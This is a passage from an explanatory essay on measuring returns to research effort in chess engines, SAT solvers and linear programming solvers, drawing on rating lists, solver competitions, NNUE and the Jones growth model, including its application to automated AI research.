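# Returns to research effort in chess engines, SAT solvers and linear programming

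## What is measured, and what returns to effort means

Chess engines, SAT solvers and linear programming solvers are computer programs that people have been improving for decades. A chess engine chooses chess moves. A SAT solver decides whether a logical formula can be true. A linear programming solver finds the best use of limited resources. All three do far more than they did in the 1990s, partly because computers became faster and partly because programmers found ways to get the same answer with less computation.

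Economists use "returns to research effort" to mean how much a technology improves for the work people put into it. For a solver, this means how much better it becomes if twice as many people work on it, and whether that changes once they have used up the easy improvements. Most technologies give poor evidence on this. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) studied computer chips, crops and medicine, but gave up on several other cases because they could not match the improvement to the research behind it. One was the falling price of light, where generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed and they saw no way to count all the relevant research. For the software discussed here, effort is still hard to measure, but improvement is easier, because anyone with a solver from 2000 and a solver from 2020 can run both on one machine, on the same problems,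 and time them.

### The three tasks

A chess engine searches through moves and scores the positions they lead to. Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The engine plays out the four lines and scores the final positions in pawns, with positive numbers favouring White: +3 and −1 after A, +0.5 and +1 after B. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so A is worth −1, B is worth +0.5, and the engine plays B. Real engines look many moves ahead, and the number of lines multiplies with each move, so much of engine design is about skipping lines that cannot affect the choice. If the engine examines B first and then finds the −1 reply to A, it can drop A without scoring the other reply, because A is already worse than B. It reaches the same decision after scoring three positions instead of four. The rest of engine design is about scoring positions,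 which Stockfish, one of the strongest open-source engines, has done since 2020 with a small, quickly updated neural network called NNUE.

SAT is short for satisfiability. A SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause in a list true. For example, the list might contain the three clauses "x or y", "not x or y", and "not y or z". A solver could try all eight combinations, but most modern solvers guess values and learn from the contradictions that follow. If the solver guesses that y is false, the first clause requires x to be true, which makes the second clause false. The solver records a new clause, "y must be true", and backs up. The third clause now requires z to be true, and the formula is satisfied whatever x is. This method, called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), matters because the number of combinations doubles with each variable.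 Three hundred variables allow about 2 × 10^90 combinations, and one recorded contradiction can rule out an enormous number of them.

Linear programming (LP) means finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression when linear constraints limit the variables. For example, a workshop earns 3 on each stool and 5 on each table. Each piece takes one hour of painting, a stool takes one plank, and a table takes three. The workshop has four hours and six planks. With x stools and y tables, the problem is to maximise 3x + 5y subject to x + y ≤ 4 and x + 3y ≤ 6, with neither variable negative. There is always a best answer at a corner of the permitted region, so the classic simplex method moves from corner to corner as long as profit rises. Here it starts with making nothing (profit 0), then moves to two tables (10), then to three stools and one table (14). It stops there because the next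 corner, four stools, brings only 12.

Mixed-integer programming (MIP) adds the rule that some variables must be whole numbers, which makes the task much harder. With seven planks, the linear optimum is two and a half stools and one and a half tables, for a profit of 15. Rounding both down gives a profit of 11. The best whole-number plan is still three stools and one table, for a profit of 14, but it can't be read directly from the linear optimum.

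### Efficiency, hardware and effort

Algorithmic efficiency, written A below, is the amount of computation a reference program needs to reach a result, divided by the amount the program being measured needs to reach the same result. In the chess example, looking at B first cuts the number of scored positions from four to three, so A rises from 1 to 4/3. Hardware progress is the amount of computation a newer machine does per second, or per dollar, divided by the amount an older machine does.

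Speedups from hardware and from algorithms multiply. Suppose a solver from 2000 took 1,000 seconds on a problem on a machine of its day, and a current solver takes 1 second on a current machine. If the old solver takes 50 seconds on the current machine, then hardware contributed a factor of 20 and algorithms a factor of 50. Running the new solver on the old machine can give a different split, because the new solver may rely on large memories or processor instructions that the old machine lacked.

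Research effort, written I, is the work people put into improving the program. Nobody observes it directly, so researchers use stand-ins. For Stockfish, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the volunteer computing network that tests proposed changes to the engine. For SAT solvers and linear programming, they counted the distinct authors of published papers on each subject.

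Either choice can mislead. A narrow measure, such as the people working on the leading chess engines, can grow much faster than a broad one, such as everyone in the world who studies game-playing programs, because it starts from a smaller base. If efficiency rose fourfold while the narrow measure rose tenfold and the broad one doubled, returns would look poor by the narrow measure and excellent by the broad one. Test counts are also ambiguous, since a rise in Fishtest runs may mean that developers had more ideas, or that volunteers donated more machines to test the same number of ideas more thoroughly. Spending can overstate effort, because a crowded field bids up wages and hires less able people. Bloom and colleagues therefore divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that a lower-paid recruit counts as less than one researcher.

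### Why the raw scores need a common scale

Chess players measure strength in Elo, a rating scale on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts their scores against each other, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. The stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the gap in points. Equal players expect half the points, a 100-point lead predicts 64%, and a 200-point lead predicts 76%. Adding 1,000 to every rating would not change any prediction, because the formula uses only the gap.

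Percentage growth in Elo is meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. An engine that climbs from 3,000 to 3,050 has gained 1.7% in rating points, but a different zero would give a different percentage. The gain can be converted to efficiency by estimating how much extra computation would have produced it. Erdil and colleagues used a relation measured by Stockfish's developers, in which a gain of d points is equivalent to a speed-up by a factor of e^(d/143). About 99 points then correspond to a doubling of computation, and the 50-point climb is an efficiency gain of about 42%. The 99-point figure comes from measurements on one engine and may differ for other engines or slower games.

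SAT competitions often report the number of problems solved within a time limit, which doesn't show how much faster one solver is than another. Suppose an old solver finishes 200 out of 300 problems in an hour and a new one finishes 240. If the old solver would have finished those 40 extra problems in 70 minutes, the new one is hardly faster. If it would have needed a year, the new one is thousands of times faster on them. The count is 240 in both cases, and it also depends on which problems the organisers picked. The counts can be converted into a measure of efficiency by giving the old solver more time until it also solves 240 problems, if it ever does.

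Running time is nearly the natural scale for measuring progress, but a better algorithm may save a factor of 2 on small problems and a factor of 1,000 on large ones, so any average depends on which problems are chosen. When the old program runs out of time, the ratio of running times gives only a lower bound on the improvement. Erdil and colleagues accept that a single efficiency number is therefore a simplification, but prefer it to having none. They suggest using the scale on which steadily compounding effort should eventually produce steadily compounding progress. For chess, that scale is the exponential of Elo, since each doubling of computation adds a roughly similar number of points.

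### The law of motion

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Others have since applied it to chips, crops and software. In the notation used here:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The growth rate is the proportional one, (1/A)·dA/dt, and θ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the current pace of progress responds to current effort. Doubling effort multiplies the pace by 2^λ, so it doubles the pace if λ = 1 and has no effect if λ = 0. If researchers duplicate one another's work, which Bloom and colleagues call "stepping on toes", we would expect λ to be between 0 and 1. They add that λ may be lower for a sudden expansion than for a gradual one, because a field that doubles within a year has little time to find new people or divide up the work. Some economists have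 also considered values above 1, which would mean that the benefits of researchers helping one another outweigh the duplication.

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast progress gets harder as efficiency, A, rises. Each doubling of A divides the pace of progress by 2^β if effort stays the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that people find easy ideas first and can find each idea only once. If β were zero, a team of constant size could deliver the same percentage improvement every year. Much of growth theory had assumed this, but Bloom and colleagues rejected it in almost every case they examined. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, for example, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971.

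A fall in output per researcher is hard to interpret without also knowing how much progress the researchers made. In chips, output per researcher fell steeply because efficiency had risen so far, which happened because effort had grown so much. The estimated β for chips is only 0.2, the lowest in the paper's main case studies, against 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, so the fall does not show that chip research had become a bad investment.

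What matters in the long run is the ratio r = λ/β, the returns exponent. To see why, move all the A terms in the law of motion to one side and integrate from time t₁ to time t₂:

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ · (the sum over time of I^λ between t₁ and t₂)

So the increase in A^β is proportional to accumulated I^λ. If effort is multiplied by k at all future dates, this increase becomes k^λ times as large. Once the starting value A(t₁)^β is small compared with the increase, A is about k^(λ/β), or k^r, times what it would have been. Doubling effort therefore eventually multiplies efficiency by about 2^r.

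A shortcut follows for fields where effort has grown at a steady rate for a long time. If efficiency also grows at a steady rate, then A^(−β)·I^λ must stay constant, so β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of I. Hence

r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of I)

The shortcut is popular because it requires only two numbers, but it fails badly when effort has not grown steadily. If effort has been flat for ten years, continued work still raises efficiency, and dividing efficiency growth by zero effort growth gives an infinite r. Even with steady growth, the influence of the starting point takes time to fade. With λ at 0.39 and effort growing 20% a year, it takes about 30 years to shrink to a tenth. For Stockfish, the shortcut gives roughly three times the value that Erdil and colleagues obtained by fitting the whole law of motion.

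### A worked case

If λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, close to the values fitted to Stockfish, then r is about 0.81. Suppose efficiency is growing at a rate of 50% a year when effort suddenly rises tenfold and stays there. The growth rate immediately rises by a factor of 10^0.39, or about 2.5, then falls because the field is using up its ideas faster. By the time efficiency has risen 6.5-fold, the growth rate is back to 50% a year, even though ten times as many people are at work.

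The comparison with a world in which effort never rose looks like this:

| Years after the rise | Efficiency, effort unchanged | Efficiency, effort tenfold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 17 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 39 | 202 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 817 | 5,050 | 6.2 |

The ratio slowly approaches 10^0.81, or about 6.5. After a single year, ten times the effort would have produced only 1.7 times the efficiency, and an observer who stopped there might conclude that returns were poor. A short surge of effort mostly tests λ, and learning much about r takes decades or very fast growth.

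In the column for unchanged effort, the growth rate falls from 50% a year to 2% over the century, even though neither exponent changes. A slowdown alone is therefore not evidence that a field has run out of improvements to find.

### Four hypotheses on one plot

A plot can show each year as a dot, with effort on the horizontal axis and efficiency on the vertical. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples.

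The exponent is stable if one value of r describes the field at both low and high effort and across decades. Under steady growth, the dots settle onto a straight line with slope r. After a sudden expansion, they first move right and later rise towards the line, as in the worked case. If people leave the field, the dots move left but keep rising a little, because the old methods remain available.

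Exhaustion is the hypothesis that gains nearly stop although effort continues. The dots keep moving right while the line bends towards the horizontal. One can think of this as β rising without limit as efficiency nears a ceiling. A low but constant slope is not exhaustion, because gains continue. With r = 0.2, each doubling of effort eventually adds only 15% to efficiency. To establish exhaustion, one has to find a bend that remains after allowing for the lag between effort and results.

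A burst is a jump in efficiency within a year or two of a new method, larger than the change in effort would predict. Stockfish's record has one in 2020, when NNUE arrived. If the method came from a neighbouring field, the measured effort leaves out the work behind it. Bursts can still fit a stable exponent over long periods. Erdil and colleagues built versions of the law of motion in which discoveries arrive at random, most of them small and a few very large, and more effort makes them arrive more often. Such a field would follow a line of constant slope on average but depart from it for years at a time. The burst hypothesis becomes a real alternative to a stable exponent when the jumps supply most of the progress and their timing depends little on effort.

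The fourth possibility is that cheaper hardware determines how fast algorithms improve, and research effort matters little. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, and suggests that this may be because faster machines let people explore more complex algorithms, some of which turn out to be more efficient. Algorithmic efficiency would then depend on the timing of chip improvements, and λ would be close to zero. Dots would rise as fast in years when effort was flat as in years when it grew rapidly, and a surge of effort would move them right without making them rise any faster afterwards. Comparisons of old and new chess engines on equal hardware test a version of this idea.

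The plot often cannot separate the first hypothesis from the fourth. If effort, computing power and efficiency all grow exponentially, the dots fall on a straight line under either hypothesis. Erdil and colleagues had this problem with data on the American economy, where productivity and the number of researchers had a correlation of 0.974. For telling λ and β apart, this made 67 years of observations equivalent to about three. They could not reject the hypothesis that λ was zero. They propose that any measure of effort should at least allow that hypothesis to be rejected, and report that in practice many measures fail this test. Episodes are informative when effort departs from its trend, either by surging or by stalling while hardware keeps improving.

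### Why it matters where effort leaves the observed range

The choice among these hypotheses makes a modest difference within the range of past experience and a larger one when extrapolating beyond it. A tenfold rise in effort eventually multiplies efficiency by 3 if r is 0.5 and by 32 if r is 1.5. A thousandfold rise multiplies it by 32 in the first case and about 32,000 in the second, while under exhaustion it may leave efficiency almost unchanged.

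Rises of that size have become a practical question in AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Testing effort on Stockfish grew about 23% a year, or roughly tenfold over eleven years.

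AI research also raises the possibility of a loop. Suppose software does all the research on making itself more efficient, and the amount of computing power, c, stays fixed. Twice the efficiency then means twice as many copies at work on the same machines, so effort equals c·A. Put this into the law of motion:

growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

How the growth rate of efficiency changes depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger, so that r is above 1, each gain in efficiency adds more to the research workforce than to the difficulty of the next gain, and the growth rate rises. The equation then predicts infinite efficiency at a finite date, so it must stop applying before that date. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. If r is below 1, efficiency keeps rising but its growth rate declines.

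How quickly the pace of progress changes depends on λ − β, which cannot be calculated from r alone. With the exponents of the worked case, the difference is −0.09 and each doubling of efficiency slows the pace by about 6%, so efficiency would have to rise about two-thousandfold before the pace halved. If λ were 0.58 instead, r would be about 1.2, and each doubling would speed the pace up by about 7%. In either case, an observer could watch several doublings and still be unable to tell whether r was above or below 1. Although the model has a sharp threshold at r = 1, an estimate slightly above or below it should not be treated as conclusive.

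The threshold also depends on particular assumptions. If computing power grows as well, effort rises faster than efficiency, and progress can accelerate with r below 1. But the loop counts only the labour of devising and writing improvements. Research also needs experiments, and better software may not greatly reduce the computing power they require. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the case where additional labour is a poor substitute for computing power. Research input then has a ceiling, however many copies are at work, and r above 1 is no longer enough for acceleration. Acceleration would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances, and a human research team of constant size could then produce it too.

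The definition of r also varies across this literature. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as 1 + λ − β, while most of the work discussed here uses λ/β. Both exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, but their values can differ. In the worked case, they are 0.91 and 0.81 respectively.

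## Chess rating lists and SAT competitions as records of progress

Chess hobbyists have rated engines since the 1980s, and researchers have run competitions for SAT solvers since 2002. Both groups recorded results as they came in, before anyone knew how much the programs would improve. Grace (2013) collected these and similar records in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Because she expected the most capable minds to be software one day, she wanted to know how fast software tends to improve, whether it improves smoothly or in jumps, and how much the number of researchers matters. She called the report a collection of first glances.

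Grace trusted competitions more than examples picked in hindsight, because people tend to pick examples that show large improvements. Competition organisers choose the problems before they know how long the solvers will take. Some bias remains, since developers may work harder on what the benchmark measures than on other things users want.

Overall, she found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. She often could not observe the two separately, so she subtracted what faster machines should have added from the total improvement. *Trends in algorithmic progress*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology to learn about AI, repeats the estimate "with low confidence" and adds nothing from after 2013.

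### Fifty Elo points a year

The longest chess record comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, or SSDF. Its members played engines against each other at tournament speed on standard machines and calculated Elo ratings from the scores. The best rating rose from 1,827 at the end of 1985 to 2,935 at the end of 2007, or about 50 points a year. Grace found the rise fairly smooth. She also cites an older estimate by L. Stephen Coles of about 40 points a year since 1960.

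Faster machines supplied some of those points. The top-rated program in 1985 ran on a 12 MHz processor, and the one in 2007 ran on a 1,200 MHz processor. Grace looked for a way to subtract the gains from hardware, but the estimates she found disagree. In the 1970s Ken Thompson matched versions of his engine Belle that differed only in speed, and found that each extra level of search added about 200 points, with smaller gains for stronger versions. David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that an extra level takes a sixfold speed-up, which works out to 77 points per doubling of speed. The usual figure on chess forums was 60 points per doubling. Grace derived only 0 to 30 from one of SSDF's own hardware changes.

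If machines double in speed every two years, faster hardware would account for 39 of the 50 points gained each year at 77 points per doubling, or 15 at 30 points per doubling. Grace reasonably concluded that the data were consistent with hardware supplying about half of the gain, but they are also consistent with a quarter or three quarters.

### The jump of 2008

At the end of 2008 the top engine on the SSDF list was rated 3,238, which was 303 points higher than the leader a year earlier. At the usual pace this gain would have taken six years. The new leader was Deep Rybka 3 by Vas Rajlich, but SSDF had also begun testing on a new machine. It had four cores running at 2.4 GHz and a 64-bit operating system, while the old machine had one core running at 1.2 GHz. The 303-point gain therefore reflects changes in both software and hardware.

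SSDF later ran Deep Rybka 3 on the old machine. ChessBase's *rybka fritz lead on the computer rating lists* reports a rating of 3,066, which is 141 points above Rybka 2.3.1 on the same machine and 161 points below Deep Rybka 3 on the new one. The new program thus accounted for a little under half of the jump. This split is rough because the rating on the old machine came from only 190 games and had a margin of error of about 50 points either way.

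The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a volunteer project that began in 2005, offer an independent check. CCRL's testers use different computers but adjust the thinking time to match a reference machine, which stayed the same throughout 2008. Banks (2008), in *CCRL 40/40, 40/4 and FRC lists updated (15-08-2008)*, reported that Rybka 3 was 110 points stronger than Rybka 2.3.2a after almost 500 games. A third list, the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), also jumped at about that time without a change of hardware. Rybka 3 therefore brought a real gain in strength, probably of 100 to 150 points.

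From 2001 to 2007, the SSDF leaders all ran on the same type of Athlon computer and gained 38 points a year. At that normal pace for a fixed machine, Rybka 3's gain would have taken three or four years.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tests the whole SSDF series for discontinuities. It assumes that Elo rises linearly and measures how many years ahead of that trend each new record was. AI Impacts looked for records at least ten years ahead and found none between 1984 and 2018. The 2008 record was four years ahead, which AI Impacts attributes partly to the new hardware.

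This is evidence against the view that bursts account for most of the progress in chess. Rybka 3's 141 points are about 7% of what SSDF's leaders gained between 1984 and 2023. Smaller bursts may still not show up in a series with one value a year, and this test period ends before Stockfish adopted NNUE in 2020.

### The flat years

After the jump, SSDF's top rating rose only three points in five years, from 3,238 in 2008 to 3,241 at the end of 2013. In some years it fell, although the older programs were still available. Deep Rybka 3, for example, dropped from 3,238 to 3,227 in two years as SSDF recalculated its ratings, with no change in program or machine. Grace, writing in 2013, saw decades of steady gains, one large jump and then no progress.

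The engines behind Rybka kept improving while its own rating stood still, so the plateau did not mean that progress was exhausted. In SSDF's 2008 tests on the new machine, the second-best engine was Deep Fritz 11, with 3,085 points. Two years later, *SSDF Rating List 2010-09-09* (Karlsson, 2010) had Naum 4.2 in second place with 3,168. The second-place rating had therefore risen by about 40 points a year. Rybka had pulled ahead early, and the other engines were catching up.

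SSDF's top rating also depended on which engines its members tested. Grace describes Houdini as the top-rated engine of 2013, yet it never led SSDF's list at the end of a year. On the CCRL list, she found that Komodo CCT, the strongest 2013 engine among those using the same number of processors, was rated 256 points above Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006. That is a gain of about 37 points a year over the jump and the flat years together, almost exactly the pace of SSDF's Athlon period.

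SSDF's own leaders later returned to that pace:

| Years | SSDF's machine | Leader's rating | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | 1.2 GHz, one core | 2,709 to 2,935 | 38 |
| 2008–2013 | 2.4 GHz, four cores | 3,238 to 3,241 | 1 |
| 2013–2016 | 2.4 GHz, four cores | 3,241 to 3,366 | 42 |
| 2017–2021 | 3.6 GHz, eight cores | 3,406 to 3,578 | 43 |

The same figures give a second estimate of the hardware share. The leader's rating rose by 869 points between 2001 and 2021, and SSDF changed its main machine only twice in that time. The first change raised Deep Rybka 3's rating by 161 points. For the second, the four engines on SSDF's final list that ran on both machines were rated 28 to 79 points higher on the faster one. That leaves roughly three quarters of the 869 points to better programs. This share is larger than Grace's half partly because SSDF was slow to replace its machines,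 so it applies better to SSDF's list than to chess on each year's best hardware.

### Ratings up to 2026

By the time SSDF closed its list at the end of 2023, the list could hardly rank the best engines. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) announced the first rating above 3,600. Lc0, a neural-network engine that runs on a graphics card, had 3,610 points after 297 games. In December, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023) put Lc0 at 3,586 after 600 games, four points ahead of Stockfish 16. The top ten entries were within 30 points of each other, with margins of error between 25 and 50 points.

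One reason for the crowding is that strong engines draw most games that start from balanced positions, so an improvement barely changes the score. Some testers therefore start from openings that favour White and have each engine play both sides. Pohl (2026) does this on fixed hardware, with 3,000 games per version. On his list of 5 December 2026, Stockfish 16 (June 2023) had a rating of 3,811 and Stockfish 19 (September 2026) had 3,905, a gain of about 30 points a year. The best development version had reached 3,920.

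The measured size of such a gain depends heavily on the openings. Pohl rates Stockfish 18 as 29 points stronger than Stockfish 17. In SCCT (2026), a hobby tournament with strong openings, the difference is only 3 points, and 73% of the games were drawn. The gain also depends on thinking time. When Stockfish adopted NNUE between versions 11 and 12, it gained 168 points in the fastest games of Computer Chess Index (2026) and 90 in the slowest. In SSDF's final list, the same two versions are 18 points apart.

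Converting Elo into efficiency depends on the conditions under which the ratings were measured. With the 99 points per doubling from Stockfish's developers, 168 points would be a threefold gain in efficiency and 18 points a gain of 13%. The two figures cannot both be right for the same improvement, so anyone who converts ratings has to measure the value of a doubling under the same conditions as the ratings.

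Subtracting an old rating from a new one measures progress only if both are on the same scale. CEGT's leading engines all lost around 200 points at the start of 2012, which Grace attributes to a change of method. CCRL has changed its time control from 40 moves in 40 minutes to 40 moves in 15 minutes, and now uses a different reference machine. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,093 on one of CCRL's lists for chess variants and 3,829 on another.

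### SAT competitions from 2007 to 2011

SAT competitions avoid the rating problem because they publish running times. Every solver gets the same problems, called instances, on the same hardware. Grace used the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, with 190,074 results on 3,015 instances. Organisers replace most instances each time, but Grace could make 189 comparisons between consecutive competitions on instances from industry or made by hand by researchers. For each, Grace divided the fastest solver's time in the later year by the fastest solver's time in the earlier year.

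The ratios were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Some instances took nearly as long as before, others became almost instant, and a few took two to ten times longer. Grace averaged the ratios, giving every instance equal weight. The original times varied by a factor of about a million, so if she had added them up, a few very slow instances would have determined the result. The average ratio was 0.65 over two years, which is a 19% cut in time per year. The cut was 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and 36% a year from 2009 to 2011.

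Grace points out that equal weighting is biased because running times depend partly on luck. Suppose two instances each take 10 seconds on average, but in the first competition one happens to take 5 seconds and the other 15. In the second competition both take 10. The ratios of new to old times are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33, so the solvers seem to have become a third slower even though their average speed hasn't changed. The true rate of progress was therefore probably higher than 19%.

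Two other choices bias the result in the same direction. The average leaves out any instance that no solver could finish in 2007 but one finished in 2009, because it has no ratio, although it may be the clearest improvement. The ordinary average of ratios also gives less weight to large speed-ups than the proportional growth rate in the law of motion does. If the ratios were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ordinary average would give a 29% cut per year, while the geometric average, which matches proportional growth, would give 39%.

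Other features of the data may overstate progress. The fastest time by any solver improves if more solvers enter, even if none is better than the previous winner, and a user with a single solver doesn't get the best time on every instance. Developers could also tune their solvers to instances that organisers had already published. Grace doubts that tuning mattered much, because progress was greater on random instances, which organisers generate afresh each time. Her figures only partly support this. Among random instances of the same type, the time at the 25th percentile fell by 12% a year and the time at the 75th percentile by 29%, compared with 19% for repeated instances.

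The faster progress after 2009 is also hard to interpret. The organisers used identical machines in 2007 and 2009, but in 2011 they switched to machines with newer processors, a slightly lower clock speed, four times the cache and sixteen times the memory. Grace thinks the difference between 13% and 36% is too large for the hardware to explain. Checking this would require running the 2009 solvers on the 2011 machines.

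Instances that were slow at first improved more:

| Fastest time in the earlier competition | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 8% | 21% | 9% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 12% | 21% | 14% |
| Over 100 seconds | 16% | 43% | 24% |

The figures are yearly reductions in solving time. The second period had a larger share of slow instances, but this explains only part of its faster progress, because times fell faster in every row than in the first period. The 21% figure for the easiest instances is based on only two instances.

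If better algorithms save more work on larger problems, they would produce a pattern like this, but luck probably exaggerates it. In the example above, chance alone makes the instance that took 15 seconds appear to improve and the one that took 5 seconds appear to get worse, so slow instances look as if they gained more. The random instances give mixed support for the pattern. At the 25th percentile, types of instance that had taken less than a second became slower, while those that had taken over 100 seconds took about an eighth as long two years later. At the 75th percentile, the slowest types improved less than those in the middle.

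Hardware that doubles in speed every two years cuts running time by 29% a year. On a logarithmic scale, a 19% cut is about 60% as much, near the bottom of Grace's range of 50 to 100%. In her conclusion, Grace rounds SAT progress to about 10% a year, which would be only 30% as much as hardware. She also reports that some mixed-integer programming solvers doubled in speed every year, twice the hardware rate, though people had singled out that field because it had improved so fast. SAT timings that João Marques-Silva selected to illustrate progress likewise show much larger gains than the competitions do. The range of 50 to 100% is best taken as the middle of a wide spread.

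### The missing record of effort

Grace wanted to relate progress to the effort behind it, but she found almost no data on effort. She notes that even when one person writes a chess engine, nobody knows how many hours it took or how much came from other people's ideas. Robert Houdart developed Houdini alone, but he said it would not be nearly as strong without two open-source engines, and counting his hours would miss most of the work that went into those engines.

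She got around the problem by assuming that effort changes little over a few years, so sudden jumps must have some other cause. This assumption is plausible for Rybka 3 but less safe for the SAT competitions, where the number and quality of entrants can change a good deal in two years. Part of the rise from 13% to 36% may reflect more people trying.

Over longer periods the assumption doesn't help, and the returns exponent r is almost unconstrained. SSDF's leaders gained 38 points a year on a fixed machine, which at 99 points per doubling is efficiency growth of about 30% a year. The shortcut from the law of motion gives r = 2.8 if effort grew steadily by 10% a year and r = 0.8 if it grew by 40%, and the rating list is consistent with both.

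Grace suggested several ways to continue the work, including running historical programs on modern machines. This would replace the guesses about hardware with measurements, though it would not show how much effort went into the programs.

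## Old and new chess engines compared on equal hardware

Several people have since taken up Grace's suggestion of running old programs on modern machines. A new chess engine's advantage over an old one on the same computer depends on the computer's speed, partly because of how engines have improved.

### How engines came to need less computation

With 30 possible moves at each turn, a full search six moves ahead (counting each player's moves separately) reaches 729 million positions. Alpha-beta search, the general form of the shortcut in the earlier example with moves A and B, picks the same move as the full search, but how much work it saves depends on the order in which the engine looks at moves. It reaches only about 54,000 positions if the best move always comes first, and saves almost nothing if the best move always comes last.

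Engines therefore try to guess the best move early. They search one move deep, then two, then three, and use the results of each round to order the moves in the next. They also store results in a table in memory, so they don't have to search a position again when a different sequence of moves leads to it.

Other techniques save more work but can cause mistakes. Pruning drops a line that looks bad, at least until a later, deeper round. A reduction searches such a line less deeply instead, and an extension searches important lines, such as checks, more deeply. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, version 15.1 follows only about 1.5 moves per turn in deep searches, although most positions offer 20 to 40. Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate that a plain search would have found.

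Small improvements in this number compound with depth. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish developers' wiki, lists how many positions each version examines to reach a given depth from the starting position. Stockfish 10 (2018) examines about 7 times as many as Stockfish 17 (2024) to reach depth 20, and 338 times as many to reach depth 49. Stockfish 17 leaves out more lines at the same nominal depth, so these ratios overstate its gain in efficiency. But their growth with depth suggests why better search methods can save more work on faster computers, which can search deeper.

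Most individual search techniques add little playing strength. In 2018 the Stockfish developer Joost VandeVondele switched off parts of the search one at a time and played 60,000 fast games for each. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121* (2018) records the results. Singular extensions, which look deeper when one move seems clearly better than the others, added 60 Elo points. Razoring, which cuts short the search of positions that look hopeless, added 2. For version 15 in 2022, Stockfish's developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept 200.

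### Why NNUE is cheap to update

Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions with a formula that experts had written by hand and tuned in test games. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* (2020) announced an alternative, a neural network first used in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The developers trained it on millions of positions scored by moderately deep searches.

A neural network would normally be too slow for an engine that scores around a million positions a second. NNUE is fast enough because neighbouring positions in a search differ by only one move. *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived page of the Chess Programming Wiki, describes the original design. The network keeps two lists of 256 running totals, one for each king. Each piece except the kings adds 256 numbers to each list, and these numbers depend on the type of piece, its square and that king's square.

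Suppose White moves a knight from g1 to f3:

1. The engine subtracts the numbers for a knight on g1 from the white king's list.
2. It adds the numbers for a knight on f3.
3. It does the same for the black king's list.
4. It passes the 512 totals through three small layers, which produce the score.

If the knight's first number is 4 on g1 and 6 on f3, moving the knight from g1 to f3 changes a running total of 20 to 22, and the engine doesn't need to process any other piece. With 30 pieces on the board besides the kings, building both lists from nothing takes 15,360 additions. Updating them takes 1,024 additions and subtractions, or 1,536 if the move is a capture. When a king moves, the engine has to rebuild that king's list, because every number in it depends on the king's square. The remaining layers need about 17,000 multiplications, but these use small whole numbers, and modern processors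 can do many of them at once.

In 2023 the Stockfish developers turned the shortcut off to measure its effect. Without it, the engine searched 46% fewer positions per second and lost 68 Elo points.

Even with the shortcut, NNUE at first roughly halved Stockfish's search speed, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, but the better scores more than made up for this. The first network that Stockfish adopted was at least 80 points stronger than the old formula, and the networks improved quickly over the following weeks. *Useful data* reports a tournament between Stockfish versions in games of about five seconds per player. Stockfish 12, the first release with NNUE, was 174 to 217 points stronger than Stockfish 11, depending on the openings. The 174-point gain was measured with unbalanced openings, and with those same openings the previous four years of work had added 231 points.

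### Christiano's two matches

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wanted to know how fast software improves when people put more research into it. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he pointed out a problem with these comparisons. A new engine may beat an old one because its methods are better at any speed, but it may also win because its developers designed it for fast computers, which the old engine's developers didn't have.

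Christiano proposed two matches to separate these effects. In the first, the old engine runs on a computer of its own time, and the experimenter measures how little computation the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on a modern computer, and the experimenter measures how much computation the old engine needs to match it. If the new engine can win with 1% of the old computer's power, software has improved a hundredfold on the task the old developers faced. If the old engine needs 10,000 times the modern computer's power, that larger figure also includes gains from adapting software to faster machines.

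He suggested Fritz, the 1995 computer world champion, as the old engine and a recent Stockfish as the new one. Both would have to use the same amount of memory on the old machine. He also wanted to exclude opening books and endgame tables if producing them had taken more computation than the old developers had available. He offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment.

### A modern engine on old computers

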